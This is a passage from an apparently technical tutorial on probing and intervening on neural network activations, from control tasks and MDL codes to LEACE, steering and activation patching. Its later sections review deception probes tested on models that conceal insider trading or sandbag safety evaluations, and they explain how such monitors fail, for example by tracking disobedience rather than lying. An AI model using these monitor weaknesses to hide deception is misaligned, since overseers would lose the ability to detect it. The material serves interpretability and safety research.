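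Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way, because a separating surface puts the new point on one side or the other. It extends in two ways if some separating surface passes exactly through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(p,N-1)$ labellings:

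$$C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1)$$

Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from a single point, gives

$$C(p,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

A probe's offset $b$ acts like a weight on an extra column that is always 1, so a probe on $d$ columns has $N=d+1$. The four sentences about Paris and Madrid lie in a plane, so $d$ is effectively 2 and $N$ is 3. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are "names Spain" and its opposite, "names France".

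With 4,096 columns, $N$ is 4,097. For 4,097 points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{4096}$, so the probe can fit all $2^{4097}$ labellings. For 8,194 points, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. The fraction it can fit drops sharply around 8,194 points, from over 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, summed this up as a capacity of two random patterns per weight. Cover also showed that a perfect fit to the training points may do little to determine the class of new ones. If all the labellings the probe can fit to 8,194 points are equally likely, then in about 98% of cases some perfectly fitting probes will put a given new point in one class and others will put it in the other. Real activations are more orderly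 because examples of one class tend to bunch together, but only a test on new data can show whether that has helped the probe classify new points correctly.

### Random labels for words

Testing a probe on new examples can show that it has only memorised its training examples, unless the same material occurs in both the training and test sets. In text, the two sets usually share words, so a probe that had memorised each word's most common part of speech could score well on sentences that were not in its training set.

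Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags, using about 40,000 training sentences. They then built a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. The random tags had about the same frequencies as the real ones. ELMo had no reason to represent them, so the probe had to learn them itself. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

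$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better than the linear one on the real tags but far better on the random ones, so its extra capacity mainly helped it memorise. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Dropout, a popular way to restrict probes by randomly setting some of their values to zero during fitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

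Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one appears to represent a property best. The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

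Pimentel and colleagues object that there is nothing wrong with memorisation, since knowing a language includes remembering its words. They also consider the control task too artificial. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. The nonlinear probe often mistook singular names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang saw this as a sign that a less selective probe can misrepresent what the network encodes, while Pimentel and colleagues saw it as a reason to use an even better probe.

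Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If activations make it easy to identify a word, they also make it easy to learn any label attached to that word. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the language model got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the study's tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity is therefore a doubtful way to rank different kinds of probe, but it does show how much of a probe's score could come from word identity alone.

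A control task must also account for any shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance) was on average 0.284 higher than the control probes' in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their success.

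### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one found a simple rule and the other memorised a long list. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, distinguish these cases by counting the bits needed to send the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in the shortest possible message. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a better probe means a shorter message. But Bob does not start with the fitted probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

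In the *online code*, Alice sends the first batch of labels without using any predictions. Alice and Bob each fit the same probe to that batch, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then refit the probe to everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible labels and batches ending at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

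where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples.

Sending eight yes-or-no labels without a probe takes 8 bits. With a probe, the first two labels still take 2 bits. If a probe fitted to these two gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two, those take 0.64 bits together. If the probe is refitted to the first four labels and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for each of the last four, those take 0.30 bits together, for a total of 2.94 bits. A rule that takes more examples to learn produces a longer message, even if the final probe is just as accurate.

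The *variational code* charges for the weights directly:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over possible weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ describes the fitted weights and how precise they need to be. A probe that works with few or imprecise weights takes fewer bits to send.

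Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a nonlinear probe. On ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code needed 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the first layer, it needed 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones, compared with about 5,100 without any predictions. They also tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was always shorter for the real ones.

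The two codes sometimes give conflicting results. Voita and Titov mention earlier work on images in which the variational code compressed far worse than the online code, and they suspect that the particular variational method was the cause. Their own results contain a smaller conflict. On the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, ELMo's second layer had a shorter online code than an untrained network (55 against 65 kilobits) but a slightly longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3). A short code also doesn't identify the property that the probe uses, because a closely correlated property would shorten the code too.

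### Untrained networks and the words alone

Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the input and the network's architecture. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on that layer identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as the 96.6% for the trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layer and 31.4 for the trained one, so the probe on the trained layer relied less on word identity.

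Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov's online code needed 462 kilobits to encode the labels using the word vectors, 294 using an untrained first layer and 192 using the trained one. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore produced more than half of the trained layer's saving over the word vectors. The untrained networks in both studies were not completely random, because they kept ELMo's trained word vectors. A trained network that only ties with an untrained one may still represent the property, since random layers can preserve information that was already easy to read.

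A baseline on the input words shows what the network's handling of context adds. Pimentel and colleagues replace each activation $R$ with $c(R)$, a vector for the word that is the same in every sentence. The *gain* is the reduction in uncertainty about the label $T$ when the probe can use the activation instead:

$$G=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

They measured this for dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject. In English, the uncertainty about the label was 4.48 bits without any input, about 1.00 bit given the two word vectors, and 0.45 bits given BERT's activations. BERT's gain over the word vectors was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the original 4.48 bits, and it was smaller in the other ten languages. A researcher who reported only BERT's score would have attributed to the network's use of context a lot of information that was already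 available from the word vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues accept the need for such baselines, but their argument about perfect probes also applies to the gain over a baseline. With a perfect probe, that gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which is a fact about the language rather than about BERT.

A baseline needs access to anything besides the model's representations that could reveal the label. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model represents the consequences of actions it does not choose. The model read the rules of a small artificial environment and picked an action, and Sion used a probe to predict how an unchosen path would continue. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 test pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the chosen action succeeded on 19.5%.

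A later version of the experiment had another shortcut, because knowing which candidate the model had chosen could reveal the target by elimination. Sion removed it by building pairs of environments that had identical activations for the candidates but differed in which unchosen path continued. Accuracy was then 52.1%, not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sion argues that such baselines are part of any claim about what a model has computed, because the claim makes little sense if the probe could have done the computation instead.

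### Location or country membership

A probe can beat these baselines and still detect something other than the property in its labels. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2 models had learned where places are. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each of 39,585 place names from around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from these activations.

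For Llama-2-70B, the largest model, a linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.911 on places left out of the fitting, and a nonlinear probe reached only 0.926. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. Explicitly prompting the model for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the location harder for the probe to predict.

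Gurnee and Tegmark then raised an objection to their own result. The model probably has a separate, nearly perpendicular direction $f_c$ for membership of each country $c$. If so, a probe could predict latitude with the weights

$$w=\sum_c \mathrm{lat}_c\,f_c$$

where $\mathrm{lat}_c$ is the average latitude of the country. It would place every town in Peru at the centre of Peru. The model would need to know only which country each place is in, and the probe would learn the shape of the world from the labels.

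A probe that predicts a place's latitude only from its country could have a very high $R^2$. Suppose countries' average latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and places within each country have a standard deviation of 5 degrees around its average. The country alone would then explain 25² / (25² + 5²) = 96% of the variance.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one whole country at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe that only adds up country features has no useful weight for a country missing from that data. For each place, they measured the *proximity error*, the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They did the same for their other datasets, which covered places in the United States and New York City and the dates of people, artworks and news headlines.

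| Llama-2-70B dataset | What they left out | Error with the group included | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death years of historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| News headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probes tended to place a country left out of training in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as "weak evidence" that the model had learned spatial features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They did not rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders. A feature for South America, for example, would put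 Peru in roughly the right region even if the model represented nothing like latitude. The results for historical figures are more convincing, since leaving out a century hardly changed the error. The results for New York City were close to chance.

The probe could also have been adding together separate location directions for cities and natural landmarks. Leaving out a whole type of place raised the error only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probes transferred well between types.

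In their last check, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the number of weights. A probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, enough to memorise a good deal, so they projected the activations onto the first *k* principal components and fitted probes to those. As *k* grew, the rank correlation rose faster than $R^2$, meaning that the probes got the order of places right much sooner than their exact coordinates. They concluded that space and time account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, and that the additional weights mostly convert the model's coordinates into human ones. The first several components separated types of entity, such as cities and landmarks, which explains why the probes needed more than a few components.

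This last argument is weaker than the test with missing countries. Features for continents or other large regions could also explain much of the variance, and they would put places in roughly the right order before the probe could predict exact positions. Neither check tests whether the model uses these directions. Gurnee and Tegmark investigated that separately with interventions.

### The same property in another dataset

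Leaving out a country tests for one suspected shortcut, while testing a probe on a dataset from another source can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. A high score on the second dataset is easy to overinterpret, though. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in two datasets, one from Twitter and one from Reddit. The best probes had an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.9 within a dataset. Probes tested on the other dataset still reached about 0.7 to 0.8, which suggests that the probes trained on each dataset had found the same feature.

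But the cosine between the directions from the two datasets was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues also ranked the same questions with both probes and compared the top 20% of each ranking. The overlap (questions in both lists divided by questions in either) was often below 0.2, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of that size.

The examples suggest that the two probes relied on different signs of a rhetorical question, each common enough in the other dataset to give a fairly good score. Among the Reddit posts, the direction learned from Reddit gave high scores to long arguments in which rhetorical questions introduced each step. The direction learned from Twitter gave high scores to short, abrupt questions, and its second-highest score went to a post that annotators had labelled as a genuine request for information. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because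 the Reddit dataset had only 384 training examples.

Probes for deception show larger failures. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several such probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set consists of role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation ("sandbagging"). Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception.

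*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used the same datasets with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compared a probe trained on the role-play scenarios with probes trained on other examples from each test dataset.

| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
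| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained the information needed to detect deception in all three datasets, since the probes in the right-hand column detected it using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. But the role-play probe had learned a direction that did not transfer well. To improve transfer, Yoo and Skapars still fitted the weights to role-play examples, but used labels from the test dataset to choose the components. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose to 0.929 for the insider-trading report and 0.832 for sandbagging.

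Taking the same number of components in order of variance did much worse on these two datasets. To choose components without test labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe what each one seemed to distinguish, then chose the 19 whose descriptions sounded most general. This raised the score to 0.881 for the insider-trading report but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. A researcher without labels from the new setting therefore has no reliable way to find the right components.

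*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the latest follow-up, identifies some of the properties other than lying that deception probes pick up. The researchers had three language models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested several existing probes, including one trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenarios. This probe gave the following results on Llama 3.3 70B.

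| Test | AUROC of the role-play probe |
|---|---|
| False answers follow a character prompt, true answers an ordinary one | 0.941 |
| Both kinds of answer follow the character prompt | 0.819 |
| The context makes the false answer more likely than the true one | 0.720 |
| The prompt describes a character who privately believes the false answer | 0.640 |
| The false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it | 0.393 |

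In the first test, a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The second test removes this shortcut. The last test includes questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. Here the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones. Nearly all the other existing probes did even worse on this test. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies dishonesty because developers train models to be honest.

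The tests with characters are open to question because von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. They acknowledge that a model playing a flat-earther on request is not clearly lying, but they chose this definition because false statements can harm users whatever the reason. The arithmetic test does not depend on this choice, since it involves no character.

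They also trained a new probe, adding examples in which the prompt tells the model to give false answers. It scored 1.000 on the formatting test, as expected, because the new examples distinguish true answers from answers that follow instructions. Its score of 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one existing probe was almost perfect on the last three tests in the table but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, and none of the known shortcuts explains why.

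### When prediction is enough

Some uses of a probe do not require knowing why it works. A company that monitors a chatbot may only want to know which conversations to examine. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues developed probes that flag high-stakes interactions, such as a model giving investment advice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that their attention probe rivalled language models fine-tuned for the same task while using up to a million times less computation.

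For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether an untrained network would score as well, or whether the probe reads a correlated property instead of the intended one. But the correlation must hold in the conversations the probe will monitor, so tests on changed data become more important. A deception monitor that partly tracks disobedience may work well on ordinary conversations, but miss a false answer that follows instructions exactly and flag a true answer that doesn't follow them.

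## Testing whether the network uses what was found

A probe that predicts well may be enough for monitoring a chatbot, but not for explaining how a network works. Later layers may not use a given principal component or probe direction, so a researcher has to intervene on the network to test whether they do.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can hold information it does not need. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In some training sets, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A nonlinear probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Chance was 50%.

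Much of this information came from the word vectors, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from an earlier model. When they started with random word vectors instead, both figures fell to between 63% and 64%. In an artificial task, networks even recorded whether a string contained the letter *c*, which they had inserted at random into half the strings. Smaller networks recorded less of this useless information.

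### Removing a direction

The simplest intervention removes a direction *u* from the activations and lets the network continue. If $\bar x$ is the average activation, the edited activation is

$$x'=x-\big(u\cdot(x-\bar x)\big)\,u$$

This gives every activation the same value along *u* and leaves the components perpendicular to *u* unchanged. In the four-sentence example, removing the truth direction turns both (11, −2, 1), for "Paris is in France", and (5, −10, 1), for "Paris is in Spain", into (8, −6, 1), so later layers can no longer distinguish the true sentence from the false one.

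The researcher then measures how much worse the network does at its task. Almost any damage to the activations can make it worse, so the standard control is to remove the same number of random directions.

Removing one probe direction is often not enough, because a new probe can find the property along another. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which fits a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

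*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the activations that BERT uses to predict words. The input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
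|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing information about either the start or the end of a phrase lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they tested. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation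 with the effect of removal (0.085), though six properties are too few for a firm conclusion.

As a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the part after the intervention. If INLP had removed only the intended property, this should have restored performance. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for five properties, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. For those labels, INLP had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, so it had almost certainly removed much other information too.

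### Erasing a property with a smaller change

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a way to erase a property while removing fewer directions. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction follows from averaging and convexity. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so if all classes share that average, the probe's average output is the same for all of them. With a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, variation around that output cannot reduce the average loss.

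LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a yes-or-no property, let δ be the difference between the two class averages and *C* the covariance matrix of the activations. If *C* is invertible, the general formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}C^{-1}(x-\bar x)}{\delta^{\top}C^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

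The fraction is proportional to the output of a linear regression probe without a ridge penalty. LEACE estimates the property with this probe and then subtracts that fraction of the difference between the averages.

Suppose again that cats add (1, 0) to an activation and happiness adds (0.6, 0.8), and that the two features are independent. Removing the direction (1, 0) also removes the 0.6 that happiness contributes to the first column. LEACE measures "cat" with a multiple of (1, −0.75), which happiness does not affect, so it sets the amount of "cat" to its average and leaves happiness intact. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods agree if the activations have the same variance in every direction.

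These smaller changes led to different conclusions about BERT. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and also tested mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had recommended over INLP. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. Each cell in the table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing random directions.

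| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP failed the random-direction control on two of the three properties. It used more than 760 projections for each of those two, and removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of a 768-dimensional space. LEACE and mean projection removed at most 45 directions and passed the control every time. BERT therefore uses dependency labels, but erasing them with LEACE reduced performance by 7 percentage points, compared with 85 for INLP.

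A network can also use a property at a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, the largest effect was at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers.

They then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several larger language models. In LLaMA 13B, the prediction loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.66. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting tokens from their frequency alone. A model that lacked only that information should not do worse than 2.66, so some of the increase probably came from the erasure disrupting the model in other ways.

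LEACE guarantees only that *linear* probes fail. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the property. In the four-sentence example, the France and Spain rows already have the same average, (0, 0, 1), so erasing the country with LEACE would change nothing. A later layer could still compute the country with one nonlinear neuron. If erasure doesn't change the output, the network may not use the property, or it may use it nonlinearly.

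### Adding a direction

Adding a direction $u$ to a representation $x$ tests whether the output changes in a particular way, whereas removal tests whether it gets worse. The edit, often called *steering*, is $x'=x+\alpha u$, where α sets the strength. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) was an early study that took a similar approach, changing a property instead of deleting it.

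The Othello experiments are good examples because the rules determine the right outcome in advance, and an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to produce exactly the right set of new moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) tests removing discs as well as flipping them. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, obtained nearly perfect edits by adding probe directions, in line with the results of Nanda and colleagues.

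The choice of control matters more when the predicted change is less specific. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays without searching ahead. In an absolute pin, a piece can't move out of the line of attack without exposing its own king. A linear probe detected pins far better than several baselines, including an untrained network. Shifting the activations along the pin direction also changed the network's evaluation of the position.

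The researchers then tried a placebo direction for a broader property, whether a king is in line with a piece that attacks along lines, such as a rook or bishop. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but a push of the same size along it had a larger effect. Although the probe was accurate and many evaluations changed, the recommended move rarely did. The network may still use pins, since the placebo property also matters in chess, but the changed evaluations are not specific evidence that it does. A control with random directions would not have revealed this.

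Adding a vector can also test whether a model can report a change in its own activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation, to the residual stream at every token of one of them. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a linear probe to identify it from the activation at the last token.

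| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Probe accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was available long before the model could report it. Before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. The model's failure also depended on the set-up. The figures above are for a vector added at layer 0. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 of the released model, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

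The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model was given none. A model so early in its training may not be able to interpret the question. The gap therefore shows that information can be present in the network without affecting the answer, but it does not show why. The released model's success also does not show that it uses the same direction as the probe.

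### Swapping values between two inputs

With removal and addition, the researcher has to choose the new value. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, takes it from the same network's run on another input. To copy the value along a direction *v* from input A to input B, we calculate

$$x_B'=x_B+(v\cdot x_A-v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

For example, copying the value −5 along the truth direction from "Madrid is in France" into "Paris is in France" is the same as subtracting 10*u*, so it gives the row for "Paris is in Spain". *Interchange accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

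Researchers usually start from inputs that the network handles correctly, as *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does, so that there is correct behaviour to explain. They also need controls for the source of the new value and for the place where they insert it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for the source by taking activations from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and for the place by swapping the same number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the supposed circuit. An effect counts as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than in both controls.

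Swapping a whole activation vector tests whether the network uses any information in that vector, and doesn't require proposing a direction first. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested a vision transformer trained to count the black shapes in an image. The model has an activation vector for each square patch of the image and one for an extra "CLS" token, which it uses to produce its answer. They took images with two objects, removed one object from a copy of each, and swapped vectors between the original and the copy.

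| Vectors | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches | probe weak, swap changes the count | probe above 90%, swap has no effect |
| CLS token | probe reaches 90%, swap has no effect | swap changes the count |

In the middle layers, Huang and Chang could change the answer from 1 to 2 by swapping only the vector of the object that both images contained, so that vector must have carried some information about the other object. They tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the objects to the CLS token at this stage, so a change to an object's vector affects the answer, but a change to the CLS token gets overwritten. By the final layers, the transfer is over and the count in the object patches no longer affects the answer.

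The weakly decodable vectors may not have contained the count itself. In one test, the original image had three objects and the copy had one. Swapping in the remaining object's vector raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The vector probably carried some evidence of additional objects, which would explain both the effect of the swap and the probe's poor accuracy.

### When a swap fails

A swap can also fail because the network stores the same information in several places. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five examples of a task, such as putting a word in capitals, followed by a new input. A probe at the last token of the examples identified with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the prompt showed. But replacing the activation there with the average activation from another task never made the model switch tasks at any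 of the 28 layers.

Setting that activation to zero did no harm either, so the model did not need it. Cheng and Zhang then replaced the activations at all the example tokens together. At layer 8, this made the model put words in capitals in 96% of trials, even though its prompt showed words being repeated. Replacing only the activations at the example outputs worked almost as well (94%), while replacing only those at the inputs never worked. The information was spread over the outputs, and changing the activation at one output left the others intact.

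The 96% figure comes from one of the most successful pairs of tasks. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Format seems to explain many of the failures. Swaps between two versions of the capitals task, with and without a full stop after the word, never succeeded. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations encode a template for the output rather than an abstract task. The probe may therefore have identified the tasks by their formats.

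An intervention can also appear to fail because the network was already performing poorly. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested how Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that answers questions about images, uses decodable information about diagrams. Intervening on the colour, shape or number of nodes caused a large drop in accuracy, so the model used that information. For some other properties, accuracy was already close to chance, so the intervention could hardly reduce it further.

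### Searching for the direction to swap

PCA and probes choose a direction before anyone tests whether the network uses it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which instead looks for the direction whose swap has the predicted effect. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, including its intermediate results. DAS then rotates activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation, while keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's outputs match what the algorithm would output after a swap of one of its intermediate results.

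Their simplest example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons compute

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8. Suppose we run it on (0, 1) and want to replace the first input's value with the 1 from (1, 1), which should change the answer to "true". Swapping neuron $h_1$ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". Neither neuron holds the first input by itself, but this direction does.

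In a harder test, the network saw two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The proposed algorithm first checks each pair separately. DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in the first layer, while swapping individual neurons reached 73% at best. Geiger and colleagues then tried to split the representation of "the left pair matches" into parts that identify the objects. This gave an accuracy of about 50%, which is chance level, so the network had stored the relation itself.

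In BERT, DAS found a representation of whether one word's meaning includes another's, as "instrument" includes "sitar", again with 100% accuracy. But when Geiger and colleagues applied the same check, they could split this representation almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The successful swap had transferred both identities together, and BERT had not yet computed the relation between the words.

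DAS is flexible enough to partly succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues found no effect in small untrained networks, but interchange accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. An untrained network is therefore a useful control. Researchers should also test the direction on new pairs of inputs, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. They must also choose how many dimensions to swap, although a version of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number.

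### When a successful swap misleads

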